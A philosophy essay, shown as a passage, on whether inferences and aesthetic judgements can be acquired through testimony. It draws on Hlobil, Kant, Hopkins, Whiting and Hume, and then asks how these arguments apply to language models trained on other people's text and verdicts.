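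Hlobil limits his thesis to conscious reasoning, so the post office case doesn't refute it. But if much of everyday inference is like that case, the thesis covers less of what people do than it first seems. The limit also matters for his bird example. Suppose a child learns from her parents that birds can fly. At first she uses this as a premise, as the weather listener used premise 3. A few years later she sees a bird and expects it to fly, without thinking of any rule or remembering who told her. By Hlobil's own description of "it's a bird, so it can fly", she may now be making a one-premise inference that she can make because of what her parents said. Hlobil has no objection to this, since he allows that training or education can lead you to take P to support Q, even when testimony is an essential part of it. He denies only that accepting the testimony is enough. He doesn't say how much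 more has to happen before the child no longer needs the rule.

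## Aesthetic judgement as the comparison case

Hlobil contrasts inferences with beliefs, which people often acquire from one another. Aesthetic judgements, like inferences, may not be acquired this way. If a friend who has seen Picasso's *Guernica* tells you that it is a great painting, you can repeat her verdict, but many philosophers would deny that you have judged the painting yourself. Perhaps inferences and aesthetic judgements fail to pass from person to person for the same reason. Hlobil's observation would then be another example of a familiar limit on testimony, and we would learn less from it about inference in particular.

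### Kant on other people's pleasure

The idea that testimony can't justify judging something beautiful goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant describes someone who doesn't find a building or a poem beautiful although a hundred people praise it, and thinks this person is right not to be swayed. Hopkins (2000), in *Beauty and Testimony*, points out that Kant did not object to testimony in general. If enough people tell you that a tower has five floors when you counted four, you have good grounds to think that you miscounted. But in Kant's view, their pleasure in the tower can never be your ground for judging it beautiful.

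Kant's reason is that a judgement of taste rests on the judge's own pleasure in the object. But he also thought that when you call the tower beautiful, you demand that everyone else agree, which you don't do when you say you like liquorice. He thought you were entitled to demand this because the pleasure comes from a harmony between imagination and understanding. Everyone who can think uses these abilities to recognise ordinary objects, so the tower ought to give them the same pleasure.

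If your friend's pleasure in the tower entitles her to demand your agreement, why doesn't it entitle you to agree before you have seen it? The need for a response to the object doesn't explain this by itself, because the judgement that a car is red needs one too, and you can learn that a car is red from someone who has looked at it. A judgement of beauty supposedly has to rest on your own response. Hopkins asks whether saying this explains why testimony fails or only restates that it does.

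Hopkins also considers whether the problem is knowing where another person's pleasure comes from. Kant required the pleasure to be free of personal interest, and your friend may like the tower because she is proud of her country for building it. Hopkins replies that this is hardly easier to rule out in your own case. And if your friend has examined her motives carefully, she can tell you that she has.

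### Wollheim's acquaintance principle

Wollheim's principle has two parts. Judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and people can transmit them to one another only "within very narrow limits". Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, shows that the first part is too weak. Suppose someone looks at a vase, measures its proportions, and concludes that it is elegant from a rule that vases of those proportions are elegant. She has experienced the vase, but she hasn't seen that it is elegant. Hopkins therefore adds that she must grasp through her experience that her belief is true.

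In other respects the principle is too strict. Many people who think the Taj Mahal is beautiful have only seen pictures of it. A picture doesn't testify that its subject is beautiful. It shows what the subject looks like and leaves the viewer to judge, and the viewer can enjoy the beauty as well as note it. This works better for some things than others. Hopkins thinks that reproductions preserve the blandness of a Hopper perfectly but lose much of Cézanne's intensity. He also makes room for imagination, since people often decide how to decorate a room by picturing the result. His revised principle says that a person's belief on an aesthetic matter is legitimate only if she

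1. has experienced the object, seen a picture of it or imagined it with her senses, and
2. grasps in that experience that the belief is true.

This still excludes testimony and most inference, including inference from what Kant called principles of taste, which are general rules for deducing that a thing is beautiful from its other properties. Hopkins allows an exception for perfect doubles, so if you know that two vases look exactly alike and that one is elegant, you can infer that the other is too.

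Whether a description could ever stand in for the object is a harder question. Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, notes that the demand for first-hand experience is misleading if adequate judgements can rest on descriptions or surrogates. Literature raises a further difficulty because, although readers usually take in a poem through their senses, the senses matter much less than they do for a painting. A poet could even compose a poem in her head and enjoy it later from memory. As Hopkins says, the "experience" the principle requires can't always be perceptual.

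### Aesthetic judgement and aesthetic belief

An aesthetic judgement, here, is a verdict on an object's aesthetic value that rests on your own experience of the object. An aesthetic belief is a belief that the object has aesthetic value, wherever it came from. A friend standing in front of *Guernica* can have both, but if you know the painting only from what she tells you, you can have only the belief.

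The definition implies that nobody can acquire an aesthetic judgement merely by accepting testimony. This isn't controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), even philosophers who defend aesthetic testimony don't claim that it lets you appreciate a work. Dominic Lopes thinks the acquaintance principle was only ever plausible as a claim about appreciation, and that people who argue over it have misread it.

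But philosophers also use "judgement" to mean a kind of belief, and some of them think you shouldn't even believe that a painting is good just because someone says so. These philosophers are called pessimists about aesthetic testimony, and their opponents are called optimists.

Pessimism comes in two forms. Unavailability pessimists hold that testimony can't give you aesthetic knowledge. Unusability pessimists hold that it can, but that you still shouldn't form the belief that way. *My Delicate Taste* (Fileva, 2023) describes the norm you would be breaking as non-epistemic, meaning that it doesn't concern whether you have knowledge. In C. Thi Nguyen's version, we engage with art more to work out our own judgements than to get them right. He compares deferring to someone else with taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon.

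The two forms of pessimism face different objections. Optimists often ask how testimony could fail to pass on aesthetic knowledge if there is any such knowledge to have. Hopkins says that this is a fair challenge to an unavailability pessimist, but irrelevant to anyone who grants that testimony makes the knowledge available.

### Whiting's argument from admiration

In *The Glass is Half Empty*, Whiting (2015) defends unavailability pessimism by looking at what people can do with a belief once they have it. A friend tells Harry that Rembrandt's *Abraham's Sacrifice* is good, without saying why. Harry believes her and comes to admire the painting, though he has no idea what is good about it. His admiration seems irrational to Whiting, who compares it with Hayley's admiration for Kelly. Hayley's admiration is based on Dave's report that Kelly ran a marathon in under three hours, and it seems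 fine, although Hayley didn't see the race.

Whiting argues that the best explanation is a fault in Harry's belief. A belief makes an attitude rational only if the belief is itself rational, and few beliefs, if any, are better suited to justify admiring a thing than the belief that it is good. So if Harry's belief doesn't make his admiration rational, the belief is probably irrational, and an irrational belief isn't knowledge.

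An optimist could reply that you need first-hand experience to admire a painting but not to believe that it is good. Whiting thinks it would be strange for the requirement to apply to admiration but not to belief. He also has to explain why it seems reasonable to want to see a film after reading a good review. He answers that the desire rests on a different belief, such as that the film is probably good or that the critic thinks it is. People do tend to say they want to see a film because "it's supposed to be good".

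Whiting's own suggestion about why pessimism is true reveals a weak point in the argument. On this suggestion, to believe that a painting is good is to believe that there is some reason to admire it, without having any particular reason in mind. Harry therefore has nothing to admire it for. This explains what is wrong with his admiration, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with his belief unless we also assume that whenever it is at all reasonable to believe that there is a reason for an attitude, the attitude must be reasonable too. This principle works for fear. If you have good grounds to think that there is something to be afraid of behind a door, it is reasonable to be afraid. It works less well for amusement. You can reasonably take a friend's word that a joke is funny, but you have nothing to laugh at until you hear it. A pessimist could reply that you shouldn't believe that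 the joke is funny either, but someone who isn't already a pessimist has no reason to accept that.

Whiting also allows that the problem may lie in knowing only that the painting is good, however you came to know it. If so, the argument is about bare beliefs more than about testimony. He is willing to concede this, because a friend's bare verdict would still give Harry no knowledge.

### The case for optimism

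Aaron Meskin is an optimist who agrees that aesthetic testimony is often poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people who talk about art are more likely than other testifiers to be insincere, because of snobbery, or incompetent, because they lack the education. That would be a reason to choose sources carefully, as with financial advice, but not a reason for a special rule about art. Meskin also notes that relying on testimony seems less objectionable when it concerns the beauty of a landscape or a mathematical proof. Other writers add lost works, which nobody alive can experience.

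Jon Robson goes further, arguing that if aesthetic judgements are anything like ordinary beliefs, optimism more or less follows, since testimony is a normal source of belief. He also questions whether people are as reluctant to rely on aesthetic testimony as they think, because they are bad at telling where their own opinions came from. For example, you may remember being impressed by a famous painting but forget how many people had told you it was impressive.

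Pessimists can point to how odd it sounds to say "*Guernica* is harrowing, but I haven't seen it". Robson's explanation is that calling a painting harrowing suggests that you have seen it, so the sentence is misleading even if the belief behind it is fine. But speakers can usually cancel such a suggestion. For example, "Jill has four cars" suggests that she has exactly four, but you can add that she may have more. Adding "but I haven't seen it" to the remark about *Guernica*, however, makes it sound worse.

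Optimists seem to have the stronger case about belief, because people travel and spend money to see works that others recommend, and this would be hard to understand if recommendations gave them almost no grounds for belief. In *Knowledge of things and aesthetic testimony*, Ranalli (2023) offers a way to keep what is attractive in pessimism while accepting that testimony can give you aesthetic knowledge. On this view, it is still better to experience the work yourself because doing so gives you a greater variety of things worth having.

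### Whether understanding can pass by testimony

Another explanation of what testimony leaves out, closer to Hlobil's, is that you have a right to an aesthetic belief only if you grasp what makes it true, and you can't get that grasp from a bare verdict. For example, you can be told that *Jaws* is suspenseful without understanding why it is.

Hazlett, in *Testimony, Understanding, and Art Criticism*, replies that people can get this understanding from testimony too, because testimony includes explaining as well as asserting. His example is a review in which the critic Roger Ebert explains that *Jaws* is suspenseful because Spielberg keeps the shark out of sight for most of the film. Ebert compares the unseen shark to Hitchcock's bomb under the table, which creates suspense as long as it doesn't go off. Hazlett says he understands the film because of this explanation, but still depends on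 Ebert as anyone depends on a testifier. He wouldn't have accepted the explanation from someone who knew nothing about films. If anyone challenged it, he could refer them to Ebert, and if it turned out to be wrong, he could blame Ebert.

The natural objection is that the reader has to put the explanation together in his own mind. Hazlett answers that this is also true of ordinary testimony. Nobody can believe a complicated sentence about tax law for you, and believing it takes some work.

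Much of Hazlett's disagreement with Hlobil is about what to call testimony. Hlobil accepts that explanations can enable people to make inferences, and his third condition sets such cases aside. But Hazlett's signs of dependence help test whether a listener has understood something for himself. Someone who has seen why the weather inference works can keep it even if the speaker turns out to be a fraud, but Hazlett would give up his account of *Jaws* if Ebert were one. This suggests that he has taken something on trust, perhaps the general claim that unseen threats are more suspenseful, and is using it as a premise. He admits that he doesn't think he could know this without Ebert. So his example may show that testimony can pass on an explanation, while leaving open whether it can pass on the insight Hlobil cares about.

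### Whether inference belongs in the same class

Hlobil considers the objection that inferences are just like aesthetic judgements, which can't be acquired by testimony either. He thinks the aesthetic case is easy to explain. A judgement counts as aesthetic only if it rests in the right way on your own sensory or emotional experience, so it can't originate in what someone else says. An objector would have to show that inference, or something it requires, must also originate in the thinker's own experience. Hlobil doesn't deny this, but he says it isn't obvious and would be a substantive claim about inference. The comparison alone therefore doesn't explain why inferences can't be acquired by testimony.

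Hlobil asks why you can't make a whole inference by accepting testimony. He also points out that it isn't enough to say that a conclusion counts as inferred because of where it came from. That explains why you can't get an inferred conclusion from testimony, but not why you can't make the whole inference that way.

His reply answers the objection, but his explanation of the aesthetic case is less informative than he suggests. Hopkins's comparison with colour shows why. We could use "eyewitness colour judgement" to mean a judgement about a thing's colour based on seeing it yourself. Nobody could acquire such a judgement from testimony, but we would learn nothing about colour from that. Unless there is some reason why the experience must be the thinker's own, a state's origin in experience doesn't explain why it can't pass between people.

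Pessimism doesn't help the objector either, because it concerns whether you may form an aesthetic belief or whether the belief would amount to knowledge. Harry believes that the Rembrandt is good, even if Whiting is right that he shouldn't. Hlobil claims that a listener who merely accepts testimony makes no inference at all, not even a bad one. So we should compare making an inference to aesthetic judgement, and accepting the conclusion on the speaker's word to aesthetic belief.

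Hlobil thinks an intuition is the only plausible candidate for the missing origin. If inferring requires that the premises seem to you to support the conclusion, then inference originates in your own experience, and the parallel with aesthetic judgement holds. This is awkward for philosophers who think that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief. They would like to say that this unusual belief resists testimony, as verdicts about art do, but they can't appeal to a seeming that they say inference doesn't need.

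Explaining an inference resembles criticism as Hopkins describes it. On that view, good critics get other people to see for themselves that a work is graceful or clumsy. Someone who explains the weather inference likewise gets the listener to see for themselves that the conclusion follows, and neither the critic nor the explainer can do this by repeating the verdict more firmly.

The weather listener's case fits Wollheim's principle less well. Someone who hasn't seen *Guernica* lacks contact with the object, but the weather listener has the whole argument in front of him and understands every sentence. He resembles the man in Kant's example, who has looked at the building and doesn't find it beautiful. He therefore needs an intuition to supply a response to the argument he already has, and showing it to him again won't help.

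Inference also differs from taste in having rules. If Kant was right that there are no principles of taste, no procedure can take you from a description of a vase to the conclusion that it is beautiful. But the weather argument is valid by rules that anyone can write down, and a simple program can check it without having any intuitions. A defender of the intuition view has to say that the program isn't inferring. Hlobil would agree, since he restricts inference to conscious reasoning by a person, but this makes the experience look more like a condition he has placed on inference than something the comparison with art has revealed. He also rejects the intuition view, on the ground that people can rationally dismiss their intuitions.

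### What a language model could have

A model trained only on text has been given other people's descriptions of *Guernica* and their verdicts on it, but never the painting itself. If language models can have beliefs, it could have the aesthetic belief that *Guernica* is a great painting, in the same way as a person who has only read about it. It couldn't have an aesthetic judgement of the painting unless descriptions can take the place of the object, a possibility Livingston raises.

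Poems are different because the model receives the whole text, which is most of what a silent reader has. The relevant kind of experience needn't be perceptual for literature, so the model's lack of eyes and ears doesn't by itself rule out its having that experience. An image model is in a similar position with a painting, because it receives a picture of the painting, and Hopkins's revised principle allows pictures.

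| | Aesthetic belief | Aesthetic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model and a painting | Possible, from verdicts and descriptions | No, unless a description can replace the painting |
| Text-only model and a poem | Possible | Only if the model experiences the poem |
| Image model and a painting | Possible | Only if the model experiences the picture |

The middle column applies only if models have beliefs, rather than merely imitating believers. The right-hand column depends on whether a model that processes a picture also experiences it, which philosophers dispute. Kant's account also requires the judgement to rest on pleasure. An image model might represent every line in a drawing, and report that the drawing is beautiful, without enjoying it.

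David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) suggests a more generous test. Hume thought that beauty depends on human feeling but that some people's verdicts deserve more weight than others. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of true critics, who have good sense and delicate feeling, have practised on many works and compared them, and are free of prejudice.

A model could arguably be what Hume calls a true critic. A large model's training data can include more works than any person could encounter, which meets the requirements of practice and comparison. Delicacy seems harder, but Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste some wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. The men proved their delicacy by detecting what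 was in the wine, and a model could do that.

This is a good reason to think that a model could be a reliable judge of art. But the men in the story also liked the wine, apart from the taint, whereas a laboratory instrument could detect the iron without liking or disliking anything. On Hume's view, the critics' feelings set the standard, so a model without feelings could predict the standard but couldn't help set it.

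A model could still be a useful source of aesthetic testimony for people. Meskin's complaint about people's aesthetic testimony concerned snobbery and lack of education. A model has no social motive for snobbery, although it may have picked up the habit if it was trained on people's verdicts.

### Taste learned from other people's verdicts

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's taste in texts can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts, with 317 million preference judgements, from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People had made these judgements in real life, for example by voting for a story on Reddit or accepting a paper. The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from this data.

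For each task they compared predictors given different information. One used only automated checks of a text, such as running a software patch against its tests. Another added written criteria for a language model to apply, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. A full model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that is small by current standards, learned directly from the texts and verdicts as well as the scores on the criteria.

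They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a text that people preferred above one that they didn't, so that guessing gives 0.5. If A is the score with programs and written criteria, and F is the score of the full model, then

share that can be put into words = (A − 0.5) / (F − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, A was 0.665 and F was 0.792, so written criteria captured about 57% of what the full model could predict. This share was usually 85% or more in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share for humour was higher than the researchers expected, at about 85% on one joke forum.

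Spangher and colleagues added more criteria to test whether the gap existed only because nobody had thought of the right ones. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score on the Reddit stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that it would level off at 0.668. They also estimated that an ideal language model applying the criteria would add at most 0.031 on any task. When they removed the influence of irrelevant features of the texts, the gap shrank but didn't close.

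This gives some support to the idea that there are no complete principles of taste. But it isn't clear that the gap has much to do with beauty, since code and mathematics also had gaps and lists of the best fiction chosen by experts had none. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks), so it may partly reflect how crowds form preferences. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the missing part is tacit knowledge, which people share but can't state.

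The study gives mixed evidence about origin. The full model ranks a new story from the story itself, without being told whether it is good, so its ranking doesn't rest on testimony about that story the way Harry's belief about the Rembrandt does. Yet everything the model learned about quality in this training came from what had pleased other people, and its task was to predict what would please them next. Kant would say that this is knowledge of other people's pleasure. An optimist could answer that people also develop taste partly by hearing what others admire, and we still call that taste their own. As with the child whose parents taught her that birds can fly, it is hard to say when the dependence on others stops mattering.

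### Verdicts that depend on the picture

An image model can look like a critic without using the image much. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to write criticism from the ability to decide whether a picture suits a purpose. In its example of a failure, a model approves a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its fine silhouette and material.

For the test of suitability, four researchers wrote 1,060 cases and kept 301. Each case gives a model an image, a situation in which someone wants to use it, and a choice of answers, nearly always yes or no. The researchers kept a case only if a model couldn't answer it from the text alone and the image's quality alone didn't settle the answer. Judging whether an image suits its use is close to what Hume expected of true critics, who judge a work in light of its purpose and intended audience.

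Claude Opus 5 answered 91.69% of the cases correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.71% and GPT-5.5 83.06%. Four models built for aesthetic assessment scored between 18.27% and 29.57%. Always answering "no" would have been right on about 62% of the yes-or-no cases, and random guessing on about half. The specialist models answered "yes" to 59–77% of these cases, but "yes" was correct for 38%. Scores so far below chance suggest that attractive pictures misled these models, although the researchers also counted answers they couldn't parse as wrong.

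Some of the specialists did fairly well at writing critiques. On one measure of overlap with the wording of reference critiques, the specialist ArtQuant-APDD scored 10.68 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7.15. Other models wrote the reference critiques, so a high score mostly shows that a model can write in the same manner. It is possible to learn how critics talk, for example by reading reviews, without learning to see what they point out.

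The strong models' results are better evidence that their verdicts depend on the object, since the text alone wasn't supposed to be enough. But a model could have learned from what people wrote that a certain kind of dress is for mourning and that mourning clothes don't suit a party. A correct answer can combine a little looking with a great deal of testimony. Hu and colleagues also found that models' decisions may not follow the visual detail that ought to settle a case, and that even a correct decision may not rest on it.

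A more direct test of a verdict's origin is to change only the decisive detail and see whether the verdict changes. If a model approves the dress both before and after an editor replaces its mourning details with festive ones, its approval didn't depend on them. If the verdict changes every time, the model is responding to the picture. That would rule out a verdict merely picked up from others, but it wouldn't show that the model experiences what it responds to, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without smelling it.

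## Which premises of the argument hold for a trained model

Hlobil says that his conclusion holds for any creature that makes inferences, so a language model isn't exempt just because it isn't human. But the listener in his argument reasons consciously, can take someone's word without working the matter out, and has access to her own past reasoning in a different way than to a colleague's. When the colleague's words change her mind, we can also ask whether she responded to a reason or the words merely affected her. We can't assume that any of this is true of a trained model.

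### Conscious reasoning by a person

One objection to applying the thesis to models is that Hlobil discusses only conscious inference by a person. If a model isn't conscious, it makes no inferences in his sense, and the thesis is only trivially true of it, as it is of a river gauge. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that many people feel compelled to describe language models as if they had inner lives like ours. We can't tell from that feeling whether models do have such inner lives.

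You can still ask whether a model that reads "P; therefore Q" can then do what a reasoner can do, or can only repeat Q. Siegel gives some reason to call this a question about inference. Boghossian holds that people who reason are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. Siegel's counterexample is someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza but stops after one and decides that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, he is responding to the salt, the greasy look, the memory of an enemy who loves pepperoni, and some moral arguments about meat. If the next bite were less salty and the grease turned out to be glare from the lights, his conclusion would weaken. A model's conclusions could depend on its inputs in this way whether or not it is conscious. Hlobil sets such cases aside but says his observation may have implications for them.

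The thesis can therefore have a second version, about function. In this version, a system can make the inference from P to Q if

1. it moves from P to Q,
2. it wouldn't do so if the premises changed and no longer supported Q,
3. it can take the same step with new subject matter, and
4. it doesn't have to go on trusting whoever stated the inference.

The functional thesis is that no system can acquire this ability merely by accepting a stated inference.

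This version doesn't mention the experience of seeing that a conclusion follows, so it can't use Hlobil's simplest explanation, that nobody can give you such an experience. It also leaves out responsibility. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that giving a reason means taking on commitments, which you may later have to repair or withdraw. A functional test can show that a model stops asserting a claim when given contrary evidence, but not that the model was ever responsible for the claim.

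The functional version also drops Hlobil's claim of conceptual impossibility, because whether words can give a system a certain ability is a causal question that we can't answer by analysing the concept of inference.

### Accepting and thinking for oneself

When your colleague says that the bridge is closed, you understand what she said and then believe it. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, sets out two principles from the philosopher Tyler Burge that match these steps. Under the Understanding Principle, if it seems to you that someone asserted P, you have a right to believe that she did, unless something counts against it. Under the Acceptance Principle, which other anti-reductionists also hold, you have a similar right to go from that belief to believing P. If you knew that your colleague liked practical jokes, you could stop after the first step.

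A model reading a prompt might have something like these two steps if one internal state represents that the text asserts the closure and another represents the closure itself. But it has no separate procedures for taking in a claim and working it out. The same layers do both, so a model may check an inference while reading it. People do this too, since it's hard to read "there are two apples and two pears, therefore there are five pieces of fruit" without noticing the mistake.

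We can still separate accepting from thinking by asking what the model's answer depends on. If it depends on the words "therefore the bridge is closed" and would stay the same whatever the river level, the model has accepted the conclusion. If it depends on the river level and would have been the same without the colleague's conclusion, the model has worked it out. The answer may also depend partly on each, so a model could be anywhere in between, whereas Hlobil's listener either sees the connection or doesn't.

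Training is further from the human case. When a model is trained on a news story, its activations may represent that a reporter is asserting something, but the training procedure adjusts the weights whether or not anything in the model amounts to believing the reporter.

### One's own reasoning and another's

In a long calculation you have to rely on steps you are no longer looking at. *Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) begins with Descartes's remark that you may know the last link of a long deduction is connected with the first, although you only remember having gone through the links in between. Burge explains this by a kind of memory he calls purely preservative. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, this memory preserves an earlier step along with its warrant, which is whatever gives you a right to believe it. You don't need an extra premise that you remember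 proving line 3, and the memory adds no warrant of its own. If line 3 rested on a measurement, it still rests on that measurement when you use it in line 20.

Burge compared testimony with this kind of memory. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) summarises his claim that the psychological processes behind both serve only to preserve beliefs, and that their reliability doesn't help justify those beliefs. On this view, a student who learns a theorem from her teacher could know it as independently of experience as the teacher, who knows it from the proof. Graham reports that Burge had given up this view by 2011. Burge now thinks that the student's warrant always rests partly on perceiving the teacher's words, though he still accepts the Acceptance Principle.

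Even Burge's early view is compatible with Hlobil's thesis, because on that view the student acquires the theorem and a warrant for it without making the teacher's inferences. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, comes closer to conflicting with the thesis. He defends the view that a listener who accepts what a speaker says can come to believe it for the speaker's reasons. But he also suggests that some reasons become available to you only when you form the belief they support, and you can't have inferred the belief from reasons that weren't available until you formed it.

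Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, rejects the comparison between memory and testimony. In his example, a detective concludes from some clues that Professor Plum is the murderer, and tells the chief of police. The detective's reasons are still the clues, even if he isn't thinking about them at that moment, while the chief's reason is that the detective says so. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the chief's position. To support this, he imagines a diary with two conclusions, one you reached for good reasons and one for bad. If you read only the conclusions, you can't reasonably believe one and doubt the other, though you could if you had remembered both conclusions and their reasons all along.

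A chain of thought resembles a diary because the model writes words down and then processes them again. The comparison is good if the software deletes yesterday's reasoning and puts only its last line into today's prompt, since the model is then relying on testimony from an earlier instance. The comparison is worse within a single answer. Barnett says that clues on unread pages of the diary don't affect whether the detective's belief is justified, but a model writing line 20 of its chain of thought has line 3 in its input, and self-attention can draw on it. The diary also preserves the detective's words but not his state of mind when he wrote them, whereas whatever the model computed at line 3 is available again at line 20, because the same weights processing the same tokens produce the same activations apart from rounding.

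Barnett also discusses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, a man with memory loss who uses a notebook so constantly that, according to them, its contents are among his beliefs. Barnett doubts that the notebook works enough like memory for this. A chain of thought is a better candidate, because the model, unlike Otto, doesn't have to look things up.

Rereading within one answer therefore looks more like memory than testimony. But the activations depend on the tokens and the weights, not on who wrote the tokens, so the model would compute the same thing if a user pasted an identical chain of thought into the place where the model's own reasoning goes. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* treats preservative memory as anaphoric, meaning that a later thought refers back to an earlier one much as "it" refers back to a noun, and concludes that the analogy with testimony has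 limits. In a model, a "so" at line 20 can refer back to line 19 in this way even if somebody else wrote line 19.

Burge would consider this a serious difference. He argues that reasoning over time requires the reasoner to retain earlier steps as her own, since otherwise she would have to acquire their warrant again each time she used them. Chat software marks which text came from the model, but the mark is only more text, and a developer can put it in front of anything. An earlier line perhaps gives the model something closer to what philosophers call a quasi-memory. Roache (2006) explains that a quasi-memory of doing something lets you infer that somebody did it, but not that you did. Similarly, a model can conclude from line 19 that somebody derived this step. Burge thinks that only a creature with genuine memories could have quasi-memories, so he might say that such a system isn't reasoning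 over time at all.

### Causes and reasons

If your colleague shouts "the river is above four metres" and you drop your phone, her words caused you to drop it but gave you no reason to. A belief can also have a cause that isn't a reason for it. In Barnett's story, the clues helped cause the chief's belief that Plum did it, but they aren't among the chief's reasons, since he has never heard of them.

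Hlobil allows that testimony could conceivably have any causal effect, but he thinks that its cognitive effects are strictly limited. If your colleague's words affected your understanding beyond a certain point, we would have to say that you were thinking for yourself and that they had only set you off. For people, the unlimited causal effects are a philosopher's supposition, because nobody knows a sentence that rewires a listener's brain to order. For models they are routine. Suppose a developer trains a model on "the river is above four metres; therefore the bridge is closed", or "P; therefore Q" for short. The procedure measures how improbable the model, with its present weights w, makes the conclusion:

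L(w) = −log Pr(Q | "P; therefore")

It then changes the weights slightly to reduce L:

new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) lists how L changes with each weight, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. After enough steps, the model will output Q when given P followed by "therefore". Neither formula has a term for whether the author is trustworthy or whether river levels have anything to do with bridges. Training on "the river is above four metres; therefore it is Tuesday" would make the model produce that conclusion too, though it might take longer.

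There is a good argument that a model trained in this way has acquired an inference from testimony. The weather listener was stuck because everything the speaker added became another premise. Training can instead change what the model does with the premises it already has, and Carroll's regress seems to show that some such change is necessary. When the trained model later gets the river level from a gauge, it can produce the closure without a reporter or a rule in its prompt, like the child who no longer consults the rule that birds can fly. It can do this because it was trained on an inference that somebody stated and offered to readers as true.

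The opposing argument is that the text caused the move without the model accepting anything. The model had no opportunity to believe or doubt the reporter, so the text acted on it as Hlobil's neuroscientists act on Hardy. What the text produced may not be an inference either. Siegel describes several ways one thought can lead to another without inference. One is association. If you associate salt with pepper, any thought about salt may make you think of pepper, whether the thought is that the soup needs salt or that salt stops cars skidding. Another is rhythm, as when thinking "sixteen people fit in this room" leads you to think "sixteen days till the next full moon". A model trained on the sentence about the river might write "closed" after any mention of a river and a bridge, even if the river is low.

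A model that has only learned to associate words is not a counterexample to Hlobil's thesis. The harder case is a model that trains on many stated inferences and can then handle new examples and reject bad ones. This model might be the creature that Hlobil couldn't make sense of, which is like neither the students who only follow the recipe for induction nor those who understand it. It performs like the students who understand, but training changed its weights until it could do so, perhaps without the text ever helping it to see something that then enabled it to infer.

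Whether this would refute the functional thesis depends on how we read the condition that testimony mustn't work by helping the listener understand. If the condition is about how the listener gets the ability, training may satisfy it. But if it is about the state the listener ends up in, no successful case could satisfy it, and the thesis would be true by definition.

Hlobil has a better reply, which is that training isn't acceptance. If you accept something on your colleague's word, you would have responded differently had you thought she was lying. The update formula doesn't explicitly depend on whether the model trusts the source, although a partly trained model might still learn differently from sources it already represents as unreliable. So a model could acquire an inference from the text of somebody's testimony without acquiring it by accepting the testimony. This reply saves the thesis,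 but we then can't conclude much from the thesis about what a model can learn from inferences stated in its training text. Testimony could have any causal effect, so we have to find that out by experiment.

### The three conditions in five cases

The table applies Hlobil's three conditions to five ways in which a model might come to move from P to Q.

| Case | Needs the testimony | No extra premise | No new understanding | Result |
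|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated inference in the prompt | Yes, if the model fails alone | Usually not met if it relies on the link | Met if it only relies on the speaker | It accepts the conclusion or uses the link as a premise |
| Stated inference in training | Yes, if the model failed before | Met unless it stores the link as a claim and recalls it | Disputed | It may gain the inference, but probably not by accepting testimony |
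| Explanation in the prompt | Yes, if the model fails alone | Can be met | Not met | It can make the inference, as Hlobil allows |
| Rereading its own chain of thought | It often needs the text | Met if earlier lines serve as steps | Not met if the text helps it take the next step | It continues its own reasoning |
| Copied weights | There is no testimony | Met | Met | The whole ability passes without anyone being told anything |

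The first condition is harder to meet than it looks when the prompt states the inference. A strong model can make the weather inference without help, so a speaker who states it adds nothing. An experimenter needs inferences that the model can't make alone but can process well enough to use when they are stated. A stated inference may help a weaker model, but only as long as it is in the prompt.

An explanation can break an inference into smaller steps for a model, as it does for people. The model's own chain of thought often does the same, so a model may need to write before it can answer. The text is then necessary, as testimony would be, but it works by letting the model take the next step itself.

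Copying a model's weights has no human counterpart. An exact copy can make every inference the original can. If people could transfer abilities this way, Hardy could have gained the ability to make all of Ramanujan's inferences. Copying doesn't refute Hlobil's thesis, because it isn't testimony. But it does show that an ability to infer can be transferred without the recipient doing any thinking, so whatever stops testimony from conveying an inference isn't a general rule that everyone must develop their own abilities.

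You could object that copying has no recipient. If the model is its weights, copying leaves one model running on two machines. If each machine runs a separate reasoner, the second reasoner is in the position of someone with quasi-memories. It may produce the sentence "I worked this out during training", but it is entitled to claim only that some model did. In distillation, the second model trains on text that the first one wrote, so distillation is a version of the second case in the table.

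### Four tests

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a dispute between people who attribute the performance of these models to human-like capacities and people who attribute it to shallow pattern matching. A correct answer after a stated inference is compatible with either view. Four changes to the situation can help to show what produced the answer:

1. Change the premises but keep the stated conclusion.
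2. Pose new problems that need the same step.
3. Vary how reliable the source is.
4. Retract the testimony.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the results would mean. Suppose that 100 problems have the form of the weather example but are much harder. Each asks for an answer in the model's own words, so guessing rarely works. The model solves 10 of them alone. When a speaker states the inference for each problem, including the conclusion, the model answers 95 correctly, but the prompt then contains the answers.

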